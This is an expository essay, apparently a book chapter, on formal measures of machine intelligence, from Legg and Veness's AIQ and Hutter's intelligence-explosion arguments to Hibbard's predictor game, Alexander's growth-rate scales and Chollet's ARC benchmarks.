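Legg and Veness stayed closer to Υ in their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes how they generated environments by choosing the bits of a program at random. Short programs then come up as often as the universal prior requires, so the estimate is a plain average over N programs:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V(π, pᵢ)

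Here V(π, pᵢ) is the reward that agent π actually earned in one run of program pᵢ.

An examiner using AIQ never has to compute an environment's complexity. This saves a lot of computation, since finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs. But the examiner knows only the length of the sampled program, and a shorter one might produce the same environment. AIQ can therefore average over environments but can't rank them by complexity, as an adaptive test would require.

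The reference machine is BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller. It has eight symbols, for moving left or right along a row of memory cells, raising or lowering the number in a cell, reading input, writing output, and starting or ending a loop. In each cycle, the program runs with the agent's latest and earlier actions on its input tape. The first symbol it writes is the reward, rescaled to between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation.

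For example, the program `,..` means "read, write, write". If the latest action comes first on the tape, the program returns that action as both reward and observation, so the best policy is always to choose the highest-numbered action.

To suit the test, Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could include chance. They threw out the roughly 10 per cent of programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also threw out programs with no read instruction or no write instruction. A program that never reads can't respond to the agent, so this removes some of the environments that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's reward-sensitivity condition excludes. They also adopted the same researchers' idea that random behaviour should score 0. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of all its rewards is reversed, so a random agent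 is as likely to lose any given amount as to gain it.

### Getting a precise estimate

A simple random sample gives a noisy average, and halving the error takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness used several techniques to reduce the work.

They sorted programs into groups by length and by the presence of certain patterns of symbols, and took more samples from groups where the results varied most. The best number of samples for a group is proportional to its share of the total probability times the standard deviation of its results. If short programs make up 40 per cent of the total probability with a standard deviation of 5, and longer ones 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, the products are 2 and 12, so six-sevenths of the samples should go to the longer programs. The final calculation weights each group's average result by its original share, 40 or 60 per cent, so the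 estimate stays unbiased. This sampling method made the test about four times as efficient. When they tested one of their agents, the method cut the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40 per cent to 20.

To compare two agents, they gave both the same programs. The variance of the difference between two estimates is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

If each estimate has a variance of 4 and the covariance is 3, the difference has a variance of 2. With separate samples, the covariance would be 0 and the difference would have a variance of 8. Using the same sample works best for two versions of the same agent, which tend to do well and badly in the same environments.

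They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, to cancel out some of the luck. For most agents this improved efficiency by less than half. Spreading the test over several processor cores made it about ten times as fast.

### The agents and their ranking

Legg and Veness tested six agents. With 100,000 cycles in each environment, they came out in this order, from lowest to highest:

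| Agent | Method |
|---|---|
| Random | Chooses every action with equal probability |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Q-learning, much as in the comparison with people |
| Q(λ) | Q-learning that also passes credit back to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | The same, but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

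Legg and Veness had expected this order. With fewer cycles to learn in, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Legg and Veness had also searched for the best settings for most of the agents, so those agents' scores reflect tuning.

MC-AIXI has two settings that make it more powerful in different ways, which allowed a finer check of AIQ. More simulation before each move consistently raised the agent's score. A larger model helped only up to a context depth of eight, though Legg and Veness thought that 50,000 cycles might have been too few for larger models to improve the score. A test that responds to small, known improvements is useful for measuring progress. But all of these agents are far simpler than a person or a modern AI system, so the results don't show whether AIQ would still rank systems correctly at higher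 levels.

The scale also has no human score. For every agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow, each test used 10,000 samples of 100,000 cycles, or a billion moves. At four seconds a move, the pace that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had assumed for people, a person would need about 127 years. A sample of 100 shorter sessions might be manageable, but the sampling error would be about ten times as large and the person would have less time to learn. People might also not enjoy the test, since Legg and Veness found the environments from programs of under five symbols uninteresting and many from programs of about 30 symbols incomprehensible.

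### What a universal test would have to find out

A low score can mean that the examiner failed to communicate with the agent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People thought she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. She would have scored zero on an intelligence test that required speech.

A universal test must therefore give every agent the same task but adapt the interface to each. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo require that an interface neither add information about the task nor hide any. Many different interfaces can meet this requirement. For example, the network of cells from the 2011 experiment can appear as a string of characters or as coloured squares. Both contain the same information, but people would do much better with the squares.

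Time is equally hard to standardise. The anytime test adjusts how long an agent has to act, but not how long it can see the information. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, could remember the positions of the numbers 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, which is too short for many people to take in even one. Some plants may respond intelligently to their surroundings, but far more slowly than any animal. The level of detail also matters, because a pattern in a sound can be too fine or too coarse for a listener to notice.

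Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call each combination of timing and detail a configuration, θ, and define the universal score as the best result over all of them:

U(π) = max over θ of the limit, as τ grows, of Υ(π, θ, τ)

Here Υ stands for any ordinary test score, and τ is the time allowed. An examiner can try only some of the configurations, and an untried one might have given a better result. A universal score is therefore normally an underestimate. Further searching can raise it but can never prove that it is final. If examiners found a better interface after the first of two tests, an unchanged system would appear to have improved on the second.

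The search can also lead to overestimates, because an agent may learn from the attempts to test it. Testers can reset a program after each attempt, but not a person or an animal.

The examiner also has to know what the agent wants. Animals will work for food, and Q-learning is designed to maximise a numerical reward, but an unfamiliar agent may not care about either. The examiner would have to infer its goals from what it does and what it resists. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo distinguish five levels of universality in tests, based on how much the examiner has to discover.

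| Level | What the examiner does not know |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant |
| 2 | The right timing and level of detail |
| 3 | Also the channel of communication |
| 4 | Also what rewards the agent |
| 5 | Also where the agent is, or whether there is one |

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is at level 5. The 2011 experiment was close to level 1, since the researchers had designed a suitable interface for each kind of agent and knew what rewarded it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that a test for every possible agent is only theoretical if it has to finish in a reasonable time. They thought universal tests were still possible in restricted settings, such as simple virtual worlds, or where the examiner already has some of this information.

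### Worlds without other agents

Even with a perfect interface, a random environment would almost never contain other intelligent beings. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that some computable environments must contain them if intelligence is computable. But the programs for such environments are extremely long, so they are almost never drawn. Good and Evil can't stand in for intelligent beings, because they repeat a fixed sequence whatever the agent does.

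This is a serious gap if human intelligence is largely social. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite experiments that Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007, in which young children and chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with the physical world, but the children had better social skills. A test without other agents could miss much of what distinguishes people from apes. It would also leave out an important part of the environment in which intelligence evolved, since animals have always had to compete, and sometimes cooperate, with other animals.

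Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggested testing many agents alone first, then putting some of similar ability into the same environments and testing them again. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012), Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo tried the idea on several learning algorithms, placing them among agents of varying intelligence to compete or cooperate. Their design drew on the Darwin-Wallace distribution, a proposal for choosing environments that already contain other agents.

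Adding other agents makes the environments more realistic, but scores again depend on a reference group, in this case the competitors and partners the examiner chooses. If these agents stay the same, they will eventually be too weak to challenge the best systems, but if the examiner replaces them with stronger ones, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

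## 2011 to 2021: What the scores would show near and beyond a singularity

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would still work after machines had passed human level. But even such a test could fail to show runaway progress, because the shape of a progress curve depends on what the score counts. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked what people inside and outside an explosion would observe. Two years earlier, David Chalmers had argued that intelligence might explode. He didn't define intelligence, because he needed only the claim that some abilities correlated with it could explode. Hutter mostly agreed, but replied that we can't infer from this argument what a society of beings with such abilities would look like.

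### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing power grows rapidly, from an intelligence explosion. The most popular argument for a singularity is about speed. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, which Hutter quotes, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once machines do it, speed doubles every two years of the machines' own time. The first doubling then takes two calendar years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after takes six months. Because the time keeps halving, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

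For the machines, however, each doubling still takes two years of their own time. If they took a test once a year by that clock, the results would show the same steady progress as before, but would show an explosion when plotted against calendar time.

Hutter considers an agent that interacts with an environment and asks what happens when either one speeds up.

| What speeds up | Effect on the agent's decisions |
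|---|---|
| Agent and environment equally | None |
| Only the environment | More information for each decision, but less thought |
| Only the agent | More thought for each decision, but less new information |

More information and more thought can both improve decisions, but he expects a limit to how much information an agent with limited computing power can use. There may also be a limit to what an agent can work out from limited information, though he finds this less clear.

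Speed alone doesn't seem to be intelligence. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises an argument by Toby Walsh that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. Hutter likewise observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. He also asks whether, if two programs always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent.

But many AI programs give better answers with more computing power. A chess program usually plays better when it has time to look further ahead. Given enough time, some algorithms find the best possible answer to simple search and planning problems, but on realistic learning problems they tend to level off below it. Hutter concludes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly.

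Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed timed and untimed versions of their intelligence test. If a system became a thousand times faster but was otherwise unchanged, its score would rise on the timed version and stay the same on the untimed one. An examiner who used both could tell a pure gain in speed from other progress.

### The view from inside and outside

Hutter imagines a society of software agents living in a simulated world. He calls these agents "insiders" and calls the people who watch from the real world "outsiders".

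If faster computers speed up the whole simulation evenly, the insiders notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If computing power grows hyperbolically, as in Solomonoff's model, the insiders can live through an endless future in a finite time outside. Extra computing power could also be used to create more insiders. No individual would then become more intelligent, but the society as a whole might. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, although Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and its quality. The lack of a clear link is a problem for Solomonoff's forecast, which measures progress by the size of the research community.

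Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this, and Cunningham and colleagues later tried to settle the question with data.

What outsiders see depends on the kind of growth. In an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into increasingly efficient computers. For a while, outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later they could monitor only rough statistical properties, Hutter argues, because an efficient society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. In an outward explosion, the insiders convert more and more matter into computers, and outsiders probably have no option but to flee. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from either side.

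This applies to people who only watch, but an examiner can ask questions, and Hutter allows that insiders might choose to communicate slowly enough for outsiders to follow. If the examiner has chosen the format of an answer, it doesn't look like noise. Outsiders could then measure an ability they didn't understand, as long as the insiders cooperated and the answers were easy to check.

### Is there a maximum?

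Hutter adopts Υ as his definition of intelligence, which has a maximum, the score of AIXI. At face value, this limit rules out an intelligence explosion.

He illustrates the problem with games. If the world consisted only of tic-tac-toe, intelligence would reach its limit as soon as agents learned the best strategy, and faster computers would not raise it further. Chess also has a best strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but the search is too large to carry out. Chess programs can therefore keep approaching the limit without reaching it.

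Suppose the best possible chess program has an intelligence of 1, and the best program available at time t has an intelligence of t. Intelligence then rises at a constant rate as t approaches 1. But someone could replace each score I with 1/(1 − I), which ranks all programs in the same order. The new scores at t = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score becomes infinite at t = 1.

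Hutter doubts that this mathematical singularity would be a real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at t. But he also considers whether, among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage on the Υ scale might decide which of them survives or gains power, as a split second can decide a race. He doesn't know where people are on the scale. He doubts that they are close to the maximum, but can't rule it out.

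To tell whether progress is explosive, the examiner therefore needs a reason to treat some steps on the scale as larger than others, such as how much work each step takes or how much it affects the world.

### Rapid progress that looks like a plateau

A simplified calculation shows how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose that problems come in levels of complexity, that level j carries a weight of 2^(−j), and that an agent solves everything up to level k and nothing above it. Its score is

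1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^(−k) = 1 − 2^(−k)

| Highest level solved, k | Score | 1/(1 − score) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.969 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 0.999999999999 | about 1 trillion |

If the rows were four successive years, the agent's level would double every year. Its score would rise by 0.03 in the first year, by 0.001 in the second and by a millionth in the third. On a graph, this accelerating progress would look like a plateau. Hutter's rescaling, by contrast, turns steady progress of one level a year into exponential growth.

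The weights of Υ are less regular than those in the calculation above, but they also favor simple tasks, and *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) suggests that the simplest tasks may count too heavily. In that calculation, scoring one percentage point higher at level 1 adds 0.005, more than all the levels above 8 are worth together. Careless mistakes on easy problems could therefore rank the better of two advanced agents below the other.

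In principle, the examiner can undo the plateau by taking a logarithm:

k = −log₂(1 − score)

This requires a very precise score. Going from level 10 to level 11 raises the score by about 0.0005, and going from 20 to 21 raises it by about 0.0000005. If the examiner draws problems at random according to their weights, an agent at level 10 fails about one problem in a thousand. Estimating an agent's failure rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of the rate, or about 0.14 levels, takes about a hundred failures, so the agent has to attempt about 100,000 problems at level 10 and 100 million at level 20.

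Errors in the answer key cause more trouble. If the key is wrong for one problem in a thousand, even a perfect agent is marked wrong that often, so the formula can't give a value much above 10.

Testing each level separately with the same number of problems, as the C-test does, takes less work. A hundred problems at each level would be enough to find roughly where an agent begins to fail, and a few errors in the answer key would hardly matter. The examiner then uses program length only to define difficulty and no longer to weight the results. The score is k itself, limited only by the hardest level the examiner has prepared. But this doesn't establish how much an extra level is worth.

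### The cost of reaching the next level

One possible answer is the amount of computing that a solver needs. Levin search, which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe as a search method based on Kt, can look for the program behind a series without knowing anything about it. It tries all programs in parallel, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. A program of k bits that needs t steps therefore finishes after a total of about

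2^k · t steps

A blind search for a 30-bit program that runs for a thousand steps takes about a trillion steps. Each extra bit doubles the work, so multiplying computing power by F adds log₂ F bits. If computing power grew fivefold every year, a blind search would gain about 2.3 bits a year. A thousandfold increase would add about 10 bits. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that exponential growth in computing power would appear as a straight line on this scale.

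Hyperbolic growth would look different, but it would not look dramatic for a long time. In the simplified form of Solomonoff's model, capacity initially grows at 10 per cent a year and becomes infinite after ten years. If all this capacity goes into blind search, the gains are as follows.

| Years from the start | Capacity | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 times | 1.0 |
| 9 | 10 times | 3.3 |
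| 9.9 | 100 times | 6.6 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 times | 10.0 |

Each bit takes half as long as the one before, so the acceleration would be visible with frequent enough testing. But after nine years of yearly tests, the total gain would be only 3.3 bits, less than steady fivefold growth adds in two years. Progress in this example exceeds the 2.3 bits a year of fivefold growth only in the last seven or eight months before the singularity, and the last row of the table falls less than four days before it. The hundredfold growth that Solomonoff expected is only 6.6 bits.

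These calculations fail for an agent that has learned something, because it doesn't need to search blindly. It can try familiar patterns first, which amounts to giving them shorter codes. Suppose a rule takes 30 bits on the reference machine but only 12 in the agent's own code. Saving 18 bits makes the search about 260,000 times shorter, which is equivalent to nearly eight years of computing power growing fivefold a year. The Perl program of 2003 had this kind of advantage on IQ questions.

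Breaking a problem into parts can shorten the search even more. A blind search for a 40-bit rule has to consider about a trillion programs. If the rule consists of two 20-bit parts and the agent can check each part separately, it has to consider only about two million. A single good idea can therefore raise an agent's level as much as many years of better hardware, and it is impossible to tell from the level alone which was responsible.

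Familiarity with common patterns can't help with every program, because there aren't enough short codes for all of them. It helps little if the examiner draws rules evenly at random. The agent may still be able to work backwards from the output. For example, a series that repeats the same twenty arbitrary digits has a fairly long program, but anyone can find the rule by reading the digits.

So the estimate of 2^k · t is most accurate for problems with no familiar structure and no clues in the output. A test made of such problems would mostly measure computing power. These problems are also unlike the ones in science or engineering that people would want a superintelligence to solve.

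### Hibbard's prediction game

Bill Hibbard had already proposed a scale with no maximum. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), he returned to his objections that Υ favours easy environments and gives agents no time to learn. He thought Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test addressed the first problem, but pointed out that it uses a finite number of environments, so it can't distinguish between agents above some level.

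In Hibbard's test, the agent (the predictor) plays a game against another program (the evader). In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins the round if the digits match; otherwise the evader wins. The predictor has learned to predict an evader if it wins every round from some point onwards.

Each evader's level depends on the computing resources it uses. An agent's score is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader.

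In one version of the test, the players are finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states and so a fixed amount of memory. An evader with one state can respond to the predictor's last digit but can't remember anything else. Only four such evaders exist: one always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the predictor's last digit, and one plays the opposite.

Hibbard describes a predictor that beats all of them. It keeps a list of possible evaders, predicts the digit that the first one on the list would play, and crosses off every evader that would have played a different digit from the one it sees. Here it plays against the evader that reverses its last digit, counting the digit before the first round as 0.

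| Round | Evaders still on the list | Prediction | Evader's digit | Crossed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 0, always 1, copy, reverse | 0 | 1 | Always 0, copy |
| 2 | Always 1, reverse | 1 | 1 | None |
| 3 | Always 1, reverse | 1 | 0 | Always 1 |
| 4 | Reverse | 0 | 0 | None |

The predictor wins every round from round 4 onwards. The same method works for evaders with any number of states, because the list is always finite. Every level therefore has a predictor that can pass it.

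No predictor can pass every level, because an evader with enough memory can run a copy of the predictor and always play the opposite digit, the same trick used in Putnam's argument against computable predictors. Every finite-state agent therefore has a finite score on Hibbard's scale, and the scale has no highest score.

He also records t, the number of rounds an agent needs before it predicts all the evaders at its level m. A more intelligent agent has a higher m or a lower t. Because t is measured in rounds, not seconds, a speed explosion alone would not change either number.

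The levels soon become too large to test completely, so an examiner would have to test a sample. Hibbard's definition gives 256 evaders with two states and about 10²⁶ with ten, counting machines that differ only in their state labels as separate.

Hibbard's other version uses Turing machines, which have unlimited memory, and sorts evaders by computing time. In his example of how the levels might begin, an evader at level 50 must take fewer than 50 steps for each move. At level 150, the limit in round n is about 50n steps. Higher levels allow computing times that grow much faster. The predictor in his proof tries every program of up to n bits in round n. That is about two billion programs in round 30, and the number roughly doubles with each later round.

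Hibbard accepted that this makes computing power an important component of intelligence. Ben Goertzel had proposed a measure that adjusts for the resources an agent uses. Hibbard found this interesting, but he also saw a use for measuring what an agent can do regardless of those resources.

### Measuring by growth rates

Ten years later, Hibbard revised his measure with Samuel Allen Alexander, an analyst at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) separates two ideas in the original measure. The first is to rate a predictor by how fast an evader's computing time can grow from round to round with the predictor still beating it. The second is Hibbard's way of assigning numbers to those growth rates, which Alexander and Hibbard call somewhat arbitrary.

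A predictor that scores one point higher beats harder opponents, but the extra point is a poor measure of how much harder they are. The scale also can't separate two predictors that pass every level, because both score infinity. The result that every score is finite covers only agents whose computing time stays within the growth rates on Hibbard's list.

*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* offers several replacements. The most familiar is the notation O(n²), which computer scientists use for computing times that eventually stay below some constant times n². A predictor is in the class O(n²) if it learns to predict every evader whose computing time is O(n²). This distinguishes growth rates finely but gives a category rather than a number.

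Another option is to use ordinal numbers, which continue after all the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. One standard system assigns a growth rate to each ordinal.

| Ordinal | Computing time in round n |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| ω | n |
| ω + 5 | n + 5 |
| ω · 2 | 2n |
| ω² | n² |
| ω^ω | nⁿ |

On this scale, the difference between two scores reflects how much faster one computing time grows than the other. A second scale covers much faster growth but has coarser steps. Both scales have an upper limit, and every predictor beyond it scores infinity. Alexander and Hibbard also define scales with hyperreal and surreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. These can distinguish all growth rates, but they depend on a mathematical object that nobody can construct, although logicians have proved it exists.

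To test a general AI system, Alexander and Hibbard would tell it to play the predictor. They admit that a system could be bad at this game but very intelligent in other ways, and compare their measure to rating an AI by its strength at chess. They also think an advanced system might plausibly go through all the growth rates it knows, assuming in turn that the evader stays within each one. Its score would then depend on its knowledge of very fast-growing functions, a specialised topic in mathematical logic.

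A more basic problem is that growth rates cannot distinguish between real computers. In each round, an evader can replay the whole game on a copy of the machine it is playing against and then play the opposite digit. Because a machine with fixed memory has a finite number of states, the replay takes time proportional to n, so no such machine reaches even the class O(n), whether it is a pocket calculator or a superintelligent computer. Hibbard's version with finite-state machines is more useful here because it compares machines by the amount of memory in the opponents they can beat.

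### Whether real numbers are too coarse

In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) also questions whether any ordinary number can measure intelligence. The paper starts from a property of the real numbers: repeatedly adding the same positive amount eventually gives a total larger than any given number.

Computing times don't have this property. A computing time of n² grows significantly faster than n, n³ grows significantly faster than n², and so on, but 2ⁿ grows faster than all of them. Suppose someone scores n, n², n³ and so on, making each score at least one point higher than the last. These scores eventually exceed any number, so no number is high enough to be the score for 2ⁿ.

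Smaller steps solve this. For example, scores of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with 1 for 2ⁿ, give the correct order, but the steps shrink towards zero. Alexander shows that any real-valued score that keeps the order must level off in this way, and adds that even tiny measurement errors would eventually be larger than the differences between scores. He suggests that this might help explain why the results of different ability tests correlate less among highly intelligent people, a pattern known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

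The weights caused the plateau in the earlier example, and a logarithm could recover the agent's level. If Alexander is right about intelligence, no formula can restore equal steps, because the problem is in the numbers themselves.

He calls it plausible, but does not prove, that there could be an endless series of AI systems, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another system significantly more intelligent than all of them. Alexander and Hibbard add only that nobody has shown the opposite. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* gives a more concrete example, a version of Υ in which certain agents all score 0 although some of them outperform others in a certain sense.

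This objection matters less for tracking progress than for theory. Examiners can only test a finite number of systems, and whole numbers are enough to rank any finite list with a full point between neighbours. The difficulty arises when someone fixes a scale in advance for every possible system. Alexander's earlier paper, *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, avoids numbers by comparing agents directly, but this gives only a ranking.

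### Who could set and mark the test?

People can easily produce problems that they can't solve. Suppose an examiner picks a 60-bit program at random and runs it for a million steps to produce a series. This takes a thousandth of a second on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. A blind search for the program on the same computer would take about 36 million years, by the formula for Levin search. The examiner knows how the series continues but couldn't work it out from the series alone.

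But the examiner doesn't know how hard the problem is, because the length of 60 bits is only an upper limit on its complexity. Much of a random program may have no effect on its output, and a 15-bit program might print the same series. To rule this out, the examiner would have to check all the shorter programs, which takes almost as much work as solving the problem by blind search. The examiner is therefore least certain about the difficulty of the problems meant to be beyond human ability.

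The answer key may also be wrong. Suppose the hidden program prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for 1,000 digits and then only 0s, and the test shows the first 1,001 digits. These all alternate, because digit 1,001 is 0 under either rule. The key gives 0 as the next digit, but the simpler rule, which keeps alternating, gives 1. If the correct answer is supposed to come from the simplest rule that fits, the key is wrong. Anyone would notice this mistake, but a similar one would go unnoticed in a series where people can see no pattern, and a superhuman agent that found a shorter rule would lose marks. Showing more of the series helps, because each extra digit rules out some of the rival programs.

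A better solution is to ask for the program as well as the next digit. The examiner can run the agent's program, check that it prints the series and count its bits without understanding how it works. If it is shorter than the examiner's own program, the examiner can correct the question's difficulty rating and answer key. The examiner can establish that one agent beat another by five bits, but not how close either came to the best possible answer, because an even shorter program might exist.

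Games can be scored without an answer key, because the rules determine who wins. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes testing agents on games written in a formal language. A game's complexity depends on the length of its description and the computing resources needed to run it. Single-player games give an absolute score, while multiplayer games rank the agents against each other. Such a ranking could continue far above human level, but it would depend on which agents took part.

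Hibbard's evaders are fixed opponents, so they avoid this dependence. But his general way to beat a strong predictor is to simulate it, and an examiner who does this needs at least as much computing power as the agent.

*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* proves that no general procedure can calculate Hibbard's original score from a predictor's program, or even decide which of two predictors scores higher. The proof takes any program M and builds a predictor that plays 1 until M halts and then plays like a much better predictor. If M halts, this predictor scores higher than one that always plays 1. Otherwise the two score the same. A procedure that could compare their scores could therefore be used to determine whether M halts, and no procedure can do that for every program.

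Playing the game gives evidence of whether an agent will pass, but not proof, because an agent that has lost a thousand rounds might win all the later ones. Hibbard suggested that future versions might let an agent pass by winning a set proportion of rounds above half. This would be easier to check, but a real contest would still have a limited number of rounds and opponents, and an agent that beat every opponent would have the highest possible score.

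## 2019 to 2026: The measures used in practice to track progress

People who follow AI progress mostly look at puzzles that humans find easy, indexes that pool many benchmarks, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. Few use a complexity-based test. Of the three measures, the puzzles are the most closely connected to algorithmic information theory. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, used the theory in 2019 to define the ability he wanted the puzzles to measure.

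### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He objected to judging machines by their skill because a person needs general ability to learn to play chess well, whereas developers can give a program the same skill through enough built-in knowledge or training data. The Perl program of 2003 got its IQ score in this way.

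His formal version treats intelligence as a property of the learner and skill as a property of the "skill programs" it writes. During training, the learner writes a skill program to respond to the situations in a task, then uses feedback to write a better one. When training ends, the last skill program is tested on new situations without the learner's help. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks is a learner, and the network it produces for one game is a skill program.

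The formula uses conditional complexity. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it gets y as free input. Let S be the shortest program with enough skill at the task, T the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and L the learner before training. Then

P = (K(S) − K(S | L)) / K(S)

G = K(S | T, L) / K(S)

P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner already contains. G is the generalisation difficulty, the share that is still missing when both L and T are available. (Chollet's text describes G as the share that L and T explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.) Experience, E, adds up the new and relevant information that the learner receives during training, again as a share of K(S). On each task the learner earns

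skill × G / (P + E)

Its intelligence is the average of this quantity over many tasks and possible courses of training, with more weight on the tasks the examiner values more.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task whose shortest solution takes 1,000 bits. The numbers are made up.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant bits built in | 200 | 600 |
| Relevant bits received in training | 300 | 200 |
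| Bits still missing, given L and T | 600 | 300 |
| G / (P + E) | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |

Learner A scores 3.2 times as high because it started with less knowledge and had more to learn. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task has almost no effect on a learner's score. The formula leaves out computing time, although Chollet suggests that others could add it, so faster hardware alone would not raise the score. Since P + E can be very small, the score has no obvious maximum, unlike Υ.

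In the C-test, the correct answer follows from the simplest rule that fits the data. Chollet argues against always choosing that rule. In his example, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if x is above 0", but the next point, −0.1, is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. He concludes that a system that always picks the simplest rule can do well only on tasks with no generalisation difficulty, because preparing for an uncertain future takes extra code. The example is less decisive than it looks, because the short rule would have been right if −0.1 had been false, and the first two points don't show which label to expect.

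Chollet also rejects a universal scale. In his view, intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, and researchers can at present sensibly assess only the range that matters to people. He accepts that a system could learn more efficiently than people or learn a wider range of things, and would count it as more intelligent. But the examiner has to choose the tasks, their values and a reference machine. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's article, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence is nothing more than that.

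### Why the ARC puzzles do not compute the formula

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score for a real system, because it is built from Kolmogorov complexities. His puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), follow his definition of intelligence only in their design.

Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then gets a new grid and must produce its partner exactly, in at most three tries. To keep priors equal, the puzzles rely only on what psychologists believe people know from birth, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with small numbers and simple geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, to limit the role of experience.

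A system's ARC score is the share of puzzles it solves. The score doesn't take program length into account, and Chollet lists "Generalization is not quantified" first among the test's weaknesses. He hoped to estimate each puzzle's generalisation difficulty from human results and compare it with an approximation of his formula. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that LeGris and colleagues later collected more than 1,700 attempts by 316 people on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Such data can show which puzzles people find hard, but not how many bits of a solution the examples leave unspecified.

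People made most of the ARC puzzles by hand, whereas a program generates the C-test's series. A developer who reverse-engineers that program can solve every series, and Chollet expected such a program to be simple, since somebody had to write it. Making puzzles by hand makes a shortcut harder to find, but it also means that no puzzle has a difficulty computed in advance.

### The record from 2020 to 2025

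The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. This resembles Levin search in a programming language suited to the test. Similar programs got the best scores for three years. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 per cent with a neural network that continued training on each puzzle's examples. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, showed that language models could make progress on the puzzles too. These figures come from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper by the non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests.

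In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have rules that take several steps to apply. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for a puzzle from the original test. That year's competition winner solved 24 per cent, using a small model and a large supply of artificial puzzles.

The foundation suspects that the companies' large models had also trained on similar puzzles, intentionally or not. A model can write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. During a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC files assign these colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score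 came from that training. Chollet had wanted a test for which nobody could produce unlimited practice material, but writing each puzzle by hand no longer ensured this once models could write puzzles too.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or select a cell, and is not told the rules or the goal. The 25 public games are easier than the 110 private ones and leave out many of their mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less.

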